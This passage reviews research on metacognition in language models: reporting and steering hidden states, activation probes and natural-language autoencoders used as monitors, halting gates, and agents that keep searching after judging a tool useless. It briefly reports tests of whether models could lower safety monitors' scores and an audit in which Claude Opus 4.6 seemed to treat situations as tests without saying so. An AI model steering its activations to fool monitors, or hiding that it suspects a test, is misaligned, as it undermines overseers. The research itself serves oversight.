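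They then ran many sentences through the model, averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens, and measured how far the average lay along the chosen direction. They labeled each sentence 1 or 0 depending on the result. In the prompt, they gave the model up to a few hundred sentences with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant.

In the *reporting* task, the model had to label a new sentence. Llama-3.1-8B improved when given more examples. It did best with the morality direction, less well with early principal components, and worst with late ones. It also fell well short of the theoretical upper limit set by an ideal observer.

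In two *control* tasks, the prompt told the model to imitate one of the labels. In one task the model wrote its own sentence, and in the other it had to shift its hidden states while processing a fixed sentence. Ji-An and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average scores under the two instructions divided by the standard deviation. For example, averages of 3 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2 would give a *d* of 1.

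The models could shift the morality direction and some early components. The effects were much smaller with a fixed sentence, and generally grew with model size and layer depth. But control wasn't very precise, since prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at other directions did.

Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models have a "metacognitive space" with far fewer dimensions than the space of hidden states. A model can report and shift activity within this space, but it can't report the rest, which also affects its behaviour. This fits the example of Claude's addition. If they are right, a prompted version of MGV's *feel* could only return signals within this space.

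### What an outsider could have guessed

The model can succeed at these tasks without access to its hidden states. If the sentences labelled 1 describe helping people and those labelled 0 describe stealing, anyone who reads the prompt can guess the next sentence's label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a test of metacognition must require *privileged access*, meaning that the model can use its internal states to get at a quantity that an observer can't reliably recover from the input and output text alone.

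In one cited case, apparent self-knowledge failed this test. A language model seemed able to report its own sampling temperature, but its reports followed the style of the text it had written. It reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

The same objection weakens the case for a metacognitive space. Moral content is visible in the words, as are the large differences between sentences that early components reflect. A late component may correspond to nothing a reader would notice. A model that learned the labels only from the text would therefore also do best with morality and worst with late components. Ji-An and colleagues say they don't claim to have found abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

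Aoki and colleagues removed the clues by having the model repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they showed it a score from 0 to 100, computed by a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. They told the model to maximise the score but not how it was computed. In one condition a more positive state earned a higher score, in another it earned a lower one, and in a third the scores were random.

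A model that could control its hidden states should have become more positive in the first condition and more negative in the second. In the main sentiment test, the four models instead tended to become more positive in all three conditions, even when the scores were random. Some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and datasets.

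Newer models do slightly better. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, ran a larger version with 42 readings, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. They scaled each reading so that 100 points covered nearly the full range found in ordinary sentences.

In the first experiment, models wrote their own sentences. Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own readings by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But each model could also write sentences that moved another model's readings by similar amounts, using only the scores, so their success with their own readings is not evidence of privileged access.

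The second experiment kept the sentence fixed for 30 turns and compared real scores with random ones. Baldelli and colleagues measured how much more real scores raised a reading than random scores did, first when the goal was to maximise the reading and then when it was to minimise it. They subtracted the second figure from the first to remove any rise unrelated to the goal. Seven of ten models showed no difference, while Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B showed consistent differences of up to 2 points. In further tests against safety monitors, no model learned to lower a monitor's score.

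The fixed-sentence experiments test control rather than reporting, and a model might be able to monitor a state that it can't change. The task is also hard, since the model has to find one direction among thousands using a few dozen numbers. The small successes aren't evidence of an internal monitor, because the surrounding program measured the hidden states and displayed the result, and the model only had to respond to it.

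### Changing the state behind a report

A cleaner test of reporting is to alter a hidden state without changing the text. A report based only on the text should stay the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses this test with pairs of competing answers.

In one example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London and then asks where he worked. The correct answer is Paris. To measure how strongly each city figures in the model's processing, the researchers took hidden states from its reasoning and inserted each one into a separate prompt, in place of a word that the model had to describe. The share of states that led the model to mention London in its description is called the *belief dominance* of London.

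This measure tracks something that affects the answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the answer a model had not chosen, the logits shifted towards it in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

They then tested whether models could report these strengths. The prompt showed 30 questions, each labelled with a low, medium or high "brain activation" score, which was the belief dominance of one of the two answers. The model then had to label new questions in the same way, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. Gemma 3 27B was right 39% to 48% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was right 46% to 54% of the time on factual questions, but only 34% to 35% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

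The prompt's wording could account for some of this. Belief dominance depended heavily on how the prompt presented the false answer, particularly on whether it asserted the answer or only mentioned it in passing, so a careful reader could use the wording to guess the label.

The researchers addressed this problem by injecting a hidden state that encoded the false answer while keeping the question unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma then rated the false answer "high" in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. Its ratings of the true answer moved in the opposite direction, but by less. Llama's reports also shifted on factual questions. On the pronoun task, Gemma's shifts were less consistent and Llama's reports didn't change.

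These reports therefore depend on internal states as well as the text. That dependence is not enough to make a monitor, because injecting a state for London may have much the same effect as mentioning London again in the question. The model would then rate London higher because the question seemed more about London, without assessing its own belief.

Another doubt is about timing, because the labels came from an earlier run in which the model reasoned about the question and answered it. In the reporting task it did neither, so it was predicting how its states would behave rather than reading them as they occurred. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call their evidence for monitoring preliminary and leave open how a model would use monitoring to update its beliefs.

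In terms of the three claims, the competing answers are present in the hidden states, an outside reader can extract them, and the model uses them to choose its answer. No one has shown here that the model also uses an estimate of their strength, for example by checking a fact when the two answers are closely matched. MGV's *assess* would have to do something like that.

### Readers in use

Companies have a practical reason to read models' hidden states, whether or not models can read their own. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, warns that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to its behaviour as the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

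A probe can detect only the property its designer chose, whereas some newer tools produce open-ended descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to turn a hidden state into a written description and a second copy to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Both copies received a higher reward when the rebuilt state matched the original more closely.

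This method needs no labels, so it avoids the problem of labels that record only the wording of a prompt. But the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the state and doesn't directly require them to be true, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model appeared to treat a situation as a test without saying so.

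The *J-lens* is a simpler tool that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts represented there. Each map averages, over many positions in many texts, how small changes in a hidden state would affect the output. Some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a version in *Circuits Updates* that groups similar hidden states and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version was more reliable at finding the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning.

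According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

People who oversee a model use these readers mainly to detect unwanted behaviour, not signs that an answer is wrong or a search is stuck. An engineer could also use them to detect those signs and pass the results back to the model as text.

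## Monitoring as a component of the network

A probe reads a network that was trained without the probe. A designer can instead make the monitor part of the network, so that it runs whenever the network does and can affect the network's next step. Psychologists built small networks of this kind long before today's language models, mainly to explain human behaviour. The closest working equivalent in language models is a trained gate that controls how long the model keeps computing.

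### A unit that measures conflict

In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) asked how the brain detects that a task needs more attention. Earlier theories described what control does but not what triggers it. Botvinick and colleagues proposed that conflict between incompatible responses triggers it. In the Stroop task, for example, a person has to name the ink colour of a colour word. If the word RED is in green ink, reading the word activates one response and looking at the ink activates another.

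In their models, each possible response is a unit with an activity level, and units for incompatible responses inhibit each other. An extra unit computes conflict from their joint activity. If two units inhibit each other with a strength of 1, conflict is the product of their activities. Activities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a conflict of 0.09, while 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.30.

Entropy also rises when two options are evenly matched, but it doesn't depend on how active they are. Activities of 0.1 and 0.1, rescaled into probabilities, have the same entropy as 0.9 and 0.9. Conflict is 0.01 for the first pair and 0.81 for the second, so it reflects the total strength of the competing responses, which a logit difference leaves out.

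Botvinick and colleagues did not train the conflict unit. They added it to three existing models of psychological tasks without changing the models' settings. Conflict was higher when a word named a different color from its ink than when the two matched, and higher when a model completed a word from its first two letters than when it read the whole word. It was also higher on errors in the flanker task, where people identify the middle letter of a string such as HHSHH. Brain scans and electrical recordings had linked the anterior cingulate cortex, a region of the frontal lobe, to the same conditions.

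On errors, conflict peaked just after the response. The network kept processing the letters, which activated the correct response while the incorrect one was still active. The unit can therefore signal a probable error without information about which answer is right.

In a second set of simulations, conflict adjusted the network's control after every trial:

next control = λ × current control + (1 − λ) × (α × conflict + β)

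λ determines how slowly control changes, and α and β set its scale. In the flanker model, λ is 0.5, α is 4.41 and β is 1.08. Control is the amount of attention on the middle letter, out of a total of 3, and the two sides share the rest equally. Without conflict, control settles at 1.08, which spreads attention almost evenly. If conflict over the next trial totals 0.30, control rises to 1.74 and the attention on each side falls from 0.96 to 0.63. A conflict of 0.09 raises control only to 1.28.

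With this feedback, the networks reproduced three findings about people: distracting letters interfere less after a trial with conflicting letters, Stroop interference shrinks when mismatched words are common, and people respond more slowly and accurately after a mistake. With control held fixed, as in the first set of simulations, the networks still perform their tasks but can't make these adjustments, which is the kind of selective damage that removing a monitor should cause.

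The unit can't detect a confident error in which the right answer never becomes active. Activities of 0.95 for the wrong response and 0.02 for the right one give a conflict of only 0.019. The unit also adjusts only a single control setting for the whole task. In *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis*, Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed that the Stroop model therefore can't explain why people show less interference for words that usually appear in a mismatched colour, even when other words in the same session usually match. They built a variant with finer control to produce this difference.

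### Networks that bet on their own answers

The conflict unit follows a fixed formula, but a monitor can also learn. In *Know thyself*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) trained a second network to bet on whether a first network was right, to model experiments in which people make a choice and then place a high or low bet on it.

In two of the three simulations, the first network learns to reproduce its input. A comparator subtracts each output from the corresponding input, and the second network uses these differences to bet high or low. It learns from examples to bet high when the first network is right and low when it is wrong. The bet therefore depends on the first network's error, not on how strongly that network favours an answer.

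The first simulation modelled a blindsight patient, who could often locate faint stimuli in his blind field but bet poorly on his answers. Fifteen pairs of networks learned to locate stimuli and bet at the same time. Pasquali and colleagues then added noise to the input to make the stimuli fainter. The published counts give the following rates:

| | High bets when right | High bets when wrong |
|---|---|---|
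| Patient, clear stimuli | 80% | 20% |
| Networks, clear stimuli | 63% | 23% |
| Patient, faint stimuli | 16% | 23% |
| Networks, faint stimuli | 37% | 9% |

Pasquali and colleagues count a bet as good if it is high after a right answer or low after a wrong one. Noise reduced the networks' good bets from 66% to 48.5%, which the paper describes as chance. But the networks still bet high four times as often when they were right as when they were wrong. The simulation therefore reproduces the fall in good bets but not the reason for it, because the networks had only become less likely to bet high, whereas the patient's bets no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all.

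The second simulation tested whether a monitor still works after the network it monitors is reset and trained on a new task. The two networks first trained on random patterns, half of which the first network learned. Pasquali and colleagues then reset the first network, froze the second, and trained the first on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. After a short training period, the first network was right 72% of the time. The second bet high on 51% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

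There was some transfer, but it was weak. After longer training, the first network was right 98% of the time, yet the second still bet low on about a third of those right answers, so it would have won more often by always betting high.

The third simulation was a card game in which some decks paid better than others. The input didn't contain the correct choice, so a comparator had nothing to check the first network's choice against. Instead, the second network took the first network's hidden units as input, and both networks learned from wins and losses. Good betting lagged behind good deck choices when the second network learned slowly, as it does in people, but betting and deck choices improved together when it learned quickly.

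Fleming and colleagues note that a two-network design can explain why confidence sometimes doesn't match performance. The design has limits as a model for AI, however. Its comparator works only because the correct output is a copy of the input, and a language model answering a question has no copy of the correct answer to compare with its own. The bets also don't affect the first network, so the design includes monitoring but not control.

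### An added output for confidence

In machine learning, the counterpart of the second network is an extra output, or *head*, that predicts whether the network's own answer is right. Training then minimises a combined penalty:

total penalty = penalty for the answer + *c* × (*q* − *y*)²

Here *q* is the head's prediction, *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *c* is the weight given to self-prediction. If the head predicts 0.8 and the answer is wrong, the squared term is 0.64.

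Such a head may have the same formula as a probe fitted afterwards, but training it together with the network can also change the hidden states it reads. The network may then learn to represent information about its likely success that it would otherwise have discarded. The training loss must still include the penalty for the answer, because a network trained only on self-prediction could score perfectly by always answering wrongly and predicting that it will be wrong.

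Most recent work on language models trains this kind of prediction into the whole model instead of adding an identifiable part. Liu and colleagues describe a method that trains reasoning models to predict facts about the solutions they are about to write, such as their length and how often they will be right. This improved accuracy, including on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Another method, which adds the correctness of the model's own answers to the training objective, improved accuracy and calibration.

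A few projects have changed the architecture itself. SAGE-nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, has extra components that analyse its own reasoning in reverse. Liu and colleagues say such designs generally maintain or improve reasoning, but caution that the evidence for them can be limited.

### Gates that decide when to stop

The *halting gate* is the built-in monitor with the most evidence behind it. It is used in *looped* language models, which apply the same block of layers several times before producing a token, adding computation without adding parameters. After each loop, the gate estimates whether the model should stop looping. Modern halting gates build on Adaptive Computation Time (2016) and PonderNet (2021), which trained networks to set their own number of steps.

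After loop *t*, the gate applies a few weights to the hidden state and outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't stopped already. Suppose the first three values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the fourth loop is the last. The chance of stopping is 0.2 at loop 1, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 at loop 2, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 at loop 3, and the remaining 0.16 at loop 4. The running total is 0.2, 0.6, 0.84 and 1. If the model is set to stop when the total reaches 0.5, it stops after loop 2, and if the threshold is 0.9, it runs all four loops.

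Ouro, a looped language model released in 2025, has such a gate. According to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026), Ouro's developers trained the gate together with the model, then refined it based on how much an extra loop improved the model's predictions. The refined gate therefore learns something close to the value of computation, which is the expected benefit of a further step.

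In October 2026, *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang) tested this gate in a model that chooses between listed options without writing any text. The model is the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Ouro, with its original weights and gate frozen, small sets of trained weights added to change how its layers behave, and eight loops instead of four. On 10,027 test questions, stopping when the gate's total passed one half gave 72.0% accuracy with an average of 4.5 loops, the same accuracy as running all eight.

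The saving is smaller than it looks, because always stopping after four loops would have given 71.6%. But the gate did adjust to difficulty, averaging 4.2 loops on questions that all three comparison models solved and 4.9 on those that only one solved. On puzzles about chains of people who accuse each other of lying, it ran for 3.6 loops when the chain had one step and 7.7 when it had 16.

The model's confidence in its answers behaved differently. Between the first and eighth loops, its average confidence rose from 0.567 to 0.660 for wrong answers and from 0.769 to 0.869 for right ones, so the gap between the two barely changed. AUROC improved only from 0.760 to 0.795. Calibration was best at the third loop and then worsened, because confidence kept rising after most answers had stopped changing.

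A gate can thus be a usable stopping rule in a model whose confidence is only a mediocre predictor of correctness. Stopping also makes sense when an answer is wrong and more loops won't fix it. Treating an early stop as a sign of a correct answer would mean using the gate for something it wasn't trained to estimate.

It is less clear that the gate has to be learned. Gan and colleagues found that it did better than stopping when successive loops gave similar probabilities, a rule that needs no training. Pagadala compared the gate with a trained probe that predicts whether the current answer will change in later loops, requiring both to keep the loss of accuracy within one percentage point. The gate saved more loops when the thresholds only had to meet this limit on the development questions, but the probe saved more when they also had to pass a stricter statistical check. Under that check,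 the probe had no demonstrated advantage over the untrained comparison of successive loops.

### From a gate's estimate to an actual saving

A gate's estimate saves computation only if something stops the loops early. Pagadala found that Ouro's released code runs every loop and then uses the gate to choose which loop's result to read. Pagadala, like Gan and colleagues, calculated savings from stored results of full runs.

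In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained gates from scratch at Apple and found that tokens ran for many more loops than the gates predicted. A common training method averages the hidden states from all the loops, weighted by the gate's probabilities, and scores only the prediction made from that average. In a model with 370 million parameters and up to eight loops, gates trained this way predicted an average of 3.74 loops per token, but with a stopping threshold of 90%, tokens ran for an average of 7.76 loops.

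One reason is that an average can be low even when much of the probability remains on the last loop. If the last loop holds 18% of the probability, the running total can't reach 90% before that loop. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because training never scored the single state the model has to use when it stops.

Scoring the prediction after every loop fixed this, but only with a strong penalty that favoured early stops. Tokens then ran for 2.83 loops on average, and the model predicted text better than a model with no gate running the same number of loops. Most of this advantage disappeared when the model generated 32 sequences together, because each batch runs until its slowest token stops. Batches ran for 4.40 loops on average, and the lead over the model with no gate fell from 0.0219 to 0.0010 bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

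Better scheduling may recover some of the saving. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a scheduler that needs one loop's notice before a token stops. A second gate, trained on the frozen Ouro model to predict the first gate's decisions, matched them closely. On grade-school mathematics problems, adaptive stopping was more accurate than running a fixed number of loops at the same average depth. The same was true of Huginn, a looped model that has no trained gate and stops when its predictions converge.

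### Modules beside the network

A monitor can also be a separate program or network that examines the main model's output, as in IBM's SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI). Brodsky's IBM article *Can AI learn to second-guess itself?* describes a fast solver, such as a language model, that always answers first. A metacognitive module then assesses whether the answer is good enough given the stakes. If not, the module can return feedback to the fast solver for another attempt, or pass the problem to a slower solver that typically reasons with explicit rules.

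The module outputs a judgement of the answer against the task's requirements, which may include a company's policies or ethical standards. Brodsky doesn't explain how the module computes plausibility or how often it is right. Francesca Rossi, who leads the work, says one or two rounds of feedback are often enough, but the article gives no figures.

Research on error detectors is more specific about signals. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, describes four types, many of them from *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules:

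| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| A model trained to recognise errors | In NASR, one network fills in a Sudoku grid, another marks the cells that look wrong, and a rule-based solver corrects them |
| Disagreement with other models | A program learns which models' disagreement tends to mean that the main model is wrong |
| Written criticism | Critic-V learned to criticise reasoning from deliberately degraded examples by GPT-4o |
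| Inconsistency | A program learns which combinations of labels are likely to be errors |

Shakarian cites a proof that even a very accurate error detector may not lead to corrections that raise overall accuracy. If there are 100 labels, learning that an image doesn't show a wolf still leaves 99 possibilities.

A poor detector can be useful if false alarms do little harm. EDCIM, which turns mathematics problems into equations, sends suspicious answers to a more powerful language model. In one test, only 48.8% of its alarms were real errors, but the system reached 87.7% accuracy. A false alarm led only to an unnecessary second attempt by the stronger model. Shakarian therefore suggests judging a detector as part of the system that responds to it. He also notes that little of this work deals with how long to think or when to stop.

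### Rewarding the behaviour directly

On a rival view, developers don't need to build a monitor. They can reward the behaviour they want, such as stopping when thinking no longer helps or stating accurate confidence, and let training determine how the network produces it.

RaM, the method by De Sabbata and colleagues, is an example. Its reward trades accuracy against length by rising with the log probability of the correct answer and falling with each token. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, a reasoning chain that doubles the probability of the correct answer adds log 2, or about 0.693, to the reward before the penalty, so it gives a net gain only if it takes at most 693 tokens. Computing the reward requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. In use, the model has to choose the length from whatever cues it has learned, and nothing requires it to represent the expected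 benefit in a readable form.

Developers can train calibration in a similar way. Suppose a model outputs confidence *q* and loses (*q* − *y*)² points, where *y* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right 70% of the time, outputting 0.7 loses 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 points on average, while outputting 1.0 loses 0.30. The model loses the fewest points on average by outputting its true chance of being right. Rewarding only right answers gives it no incentive to do this.

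Gan and colleagues added a penalty of this kind, applied to the probabilities of all the listed options, to the usual training penalty. Removing the added penalty raised the calibration error after eight loops from 0.093 to 0.104, and the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered firmly from 17.5% to 20.0%. These effects are fairly small, and confidence in wrong answers rose even with the penalty in place.

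Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which rewards self-assessment more directly. It uses the accuracy of a model's judgements about itself to adjust how strongly training reinforces each answer. Models became better at matching their stated confidence to their internal confidence and at predicting their own performance. This matters because a model's confidence can be accurate without faithfully reporting an internal state, or faithful without being accurate.

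The two approaches can also be combined. Liu and colleagues mention a method for reducing repetitive reasoning that separates reasoning from control and optimises each independently. Accuracy rose and the models used fewer tokens.

### What a separate part adds

A separate monitor makes it easier to find out why a system failed. An engineer can log a gate's output beside the loop at which the model stopped, and tell whether the estimate or the threshold was wrong. Wu and colleagues traced their models' waste to the difference between predicted and actual loops this way. With a model trained only to write shorter chains, the engineer has the chains and their lengths but no estimate to compare them with.

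*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a gate's probabilities often determine how much each loop counts in training. When they do, training the gate also changes what the rest of the network learns to do at each loop, so comparing models trained with and without a gate can't show how much of the difference comes from monitoring.

Both approaches have mixed results when transferred to new tasks. Pagadala chose thresholds on development data, then tested them on two unfamiliar benchmarks. On one, Social IQa, the trained probe stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.26 percentage points of accuracy, exceeding its one-point limit. Ouro's own gate stayed within the limit. Breadth of training may explain the difference, since the gate was trained along with the whole model, while the probe was trained on six sets of multiple-choice questions.

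Task variety seems to matter for direct training too. Liu and colleagues report that one method for teaching calibrated confidence by imitation carried over to other tasks only after training on several tasks together, while RLMF improved self-assessment more generally. They say the reasons for this difference have not been explored.

**Changes to the main network.** A monitor that reads hidden states may fail when further training changes what those states represent. The betting network in the card game has this weakness because it learned from one particular set of hidden units. The betting network in the grammar task still worked after Pasquali and colleagues reset the main network. It used the difference between the main network's input and output, which means the same thing in any network of that design.

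Ouro's gate reads hidden states and still worked after Gan and colleagues adapted the layers and doubled the number of loops. But they left most of the weights unchanged, so this is not evidence that a gate would still work after full retraining or in another model. A module that uses only answers is easier to move to another model, but one trained on the old model's mistakes may miss new kinds of mistakes.

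Directly trained behaviour has no separate part that can become outdated when the network changes, but further training can still damage it. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems worsened Qwen3-8B's calibration. A developer would notice such a change only by grading the model's answers again.

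## From monitoring to control

An accurate estimate of how a task is going has no effect unless something acts on it. Nelson and Narens called an unused estimate of this kind "monitoring without control", and *Agentic Large Language Models* treats it as a case of the *knowing–doing gap*. Several experiments from 2026 measured monitoring and control separately.

### A search tool that fails silently

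In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task in which a good monitor should lead to a simple action. The agent answers a question by searching ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts it needs. It has eight actions in total, and each can be a search, a keyword lookup or a final answer. When the tool fails, it returns a paragraph from another question's collection without an error message, so the agent receives fluent text that doesn't help.

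Leaving a tool at the first useless result would be a mistake, because a better query might work or the tool might recover. The researchers therefore used six patterns of tool behavior: the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. Agents that always leave early and agents that never leave do badly on different patterns.

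After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent on the copy whether the result was useful or useless, so the question didn't affect the original run. Every agent whose judgements they recorded called 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results useless. But the agents didn't call everything useless. When a paragraph with the needed facts first appeared, four of five models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, and the fifth 57%.

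Yet most agents rarely stopped searching. After five useless judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. On the rest, they searched until the budget ran out. Claude Haiku 4.5 made five useless judgements in a row on 284 questions and went on to answer only one of them. When the program forced it to answer right after the fifth judgement, it got 114 right.

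The agents might have kept searching because they expected further searching to help. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked three small models to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, but Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where, by its own estimates, answering was the better choice.

### Evidence or deadline

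A success rate doesn't show what made an agent stop. An agent that always answers just before its budget runs out can score as well as one that responds to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step of different runs:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest was useless but an earlier one was useful)

If an agent answers after five results 40% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, Δ is 0.30, and the agent is responding to the longer run of useless results. An agent that stops at a fixed step or at the deadline has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ means that the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful, which can be sensible. A second analysis separated that effect from the effect of a longer useless run. Even then, each further useless judgement lowered the chance of answering by only 1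 to 2 percentage points in the three smallest models.

The researchers then changed what the agent was told or what the surrounding program did. The table gives the range of Δ across four open models, and the success rate of the largest, Qwen3-32B, averaged over the six patterns.

| Condition | Δ | Qwen3-32B success |
|---|---|---|
| No help | −0.11 to −0.02 | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 51.7% |
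| Permission, plus a stated budget and countdown | −0.20 to 0.00 | 58.1% |
| Permission, plus a stated rule: stop after five useless results in a row | −0.31 to +0.09 | 52.6% |
| Stated budget, plus a price for each search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 57.5% |
| Visible count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | not tested |
| Program enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | 57.2% |

With permission, Qwen3-8B answered early regardless of the evidence. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before receiving any real result. With a stated budget, the three smallest models answered only at the last action. Doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many searches on a failing tool but were no more successful. Only two of the four models followed the stated rule, and only partly.

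The visible count tests whether agents judge each result correctly but lose track of the running total. This could plausibly happen, because Xue and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning rely mostly on the last few items in a sequence. The program wrote the agent's latest judgement and the running count into the conversation, then asked the agent to choose between continuing and answering. The agents still didn't stop according to the count.

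To enforce the rule, the program removed the search and lookup actions after the fifth useless judgement in a row, so that the agent could only answer. This makes Δ positive by construction, so success and effort are more informative. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points in the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget didn't move the stopping point.

Telling the model its budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule for three of the open models, and better for Qwen2.5-7B, which otherwise tends to answer too early. The rule's advantage is that the model doesn't use up whatever budget it has. With a budget of 16 actions and a failing tool, Qwen3-8B made 12.0 tool calls per question when told its budget and 5.5 under the rule.

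### Who is doing the monitoring

When the model judges a paragraph useless, it is assessing the tool's output, not the agent's own progress. A run of such judgements indicates that the search is stuck, and in this experiment the program counts them, so the explicit monitor is partly in the model and partly in the code.

Zhang and colleagues tried a detector that flags any result containing fewer than a quarter of the question's content words. It did about as well as the agents' own judgements when the useless paragraphs came from other questions, because those paragraphs were usually off topic. When the useless paragraphs were on topic, the three smallest models succeeded on 14% to 19% of questions with their own judgements and on 6% to 14% with the detector. A model's judgement seems to be more useful when failures are harder to recognise.

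The rule is also crude. Its cutoff of five failures suited tools that recovered after three or fewer. When the tool recovered only after five, enforcing the rule lowered success by about 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B, because the program stopped just before the results improved.

Stronger agents may need less help, but the evidence is weak because Claude Sonnet 5 ran on only 100 questions. It was the only agent whose unaided decisions to stop depended partly on the evidence. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed from the third result. Even so, it exhausted its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule applied.

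Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length made it quicker to give up on a tool, but no better at choosing when to do so. In its reasoning mode, it answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool, up from 11%. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, it answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

### Two ratings and a boundary

Stopping a failing search is one use for a monitor. Another is deciding which problems deserve a second attempt. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a *metacognitive harness* for this, a surrounding program that turns a model's self-ratings into decisions. It has five stages:

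1. Before solving the problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer, and gives a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem.
3. In the same reply, it rates its confidence that the answer is right and gives a reason.
4. A classifier uses the two ratings to choose between stopping and retrying. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to try a different method. It gets up to four attempts.
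5. If there are several attempts, a fresh call to the model sees them in random order, without the ratings, and picks one.

The classifier is a *support vector machine*, which finds a boundary between two groups of points. It learns this boundary from 100 graded problems that do not appear in the later tests. Each problem is a point whose coordinates are the two ratings, and the boundary separates the problems the model got right from those it got wrong. Models use the rating scale differently, so each needs its own boundary.

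In one example, the model had to find the resistance of a resistor network shown in a diagram. Its first rating was 0.45. It misread the diagram, answered 4R and gave a confidence of 0.72, which led to a retry. On the second attempt, it counted the resistors again and gave the correct answer, 2R. Its confidence rose sharply and the harness stopped.

An easy programming problem shows why the second rating matters. The model rated the problem 0.30 before attempting it and 0.99 afterwards, so the harness stopped after one correct attempt. Cao and colleagues say the first rating was low because the model was rating whether it knew that particular problem, not whether it could solve one like it.

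The last stage hides the confidence ratings because they are a poor guide for choosing between attempts, though they were more useful for finding problems to retry. Ratings varied little between attempts at the same problem, with a median standard deviation of 0.048, compared with 0.270 across problems.

### What the harness gains

Cao and colleagues tested the harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions: 668 expert-level questions (mostly in science and mathematics), 388 programming problems, and 803 questions that require reasoning about images.

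| Method | Correct | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Self-Refine (criticise and revise) | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a model chooses the final answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness was more accurate than the best baseline at 55% of its cost. Self-Refine cost less per percentage point gained, about 4 cents compared with 6 cents for the harness. Cao and colleagues also report beating the top entries on public leaderboards, but those rankings are from April 2026 and are out of date.

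The harness also adds retries, feedback and a final selection, so the ratings don't account for all of the gain from 48.3% to 56.9%. To separate these effects, the researchers removed or replaced parts of the harness on 100 questions. A single attempt was right 44% of the time, retrying at random with the same average number of attempts 45.7%, and the full harness 47%. On these figures, the ratings account for 1.3 of the 3 percentage points, or about one question in 100.

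Such small differences are hard to interpret because the 95% confidence interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%. Dropping the first rating gave 45% and dropping the second gave 42%, which is less than a single attempt achieves, but neither result is clearly different from 47%.

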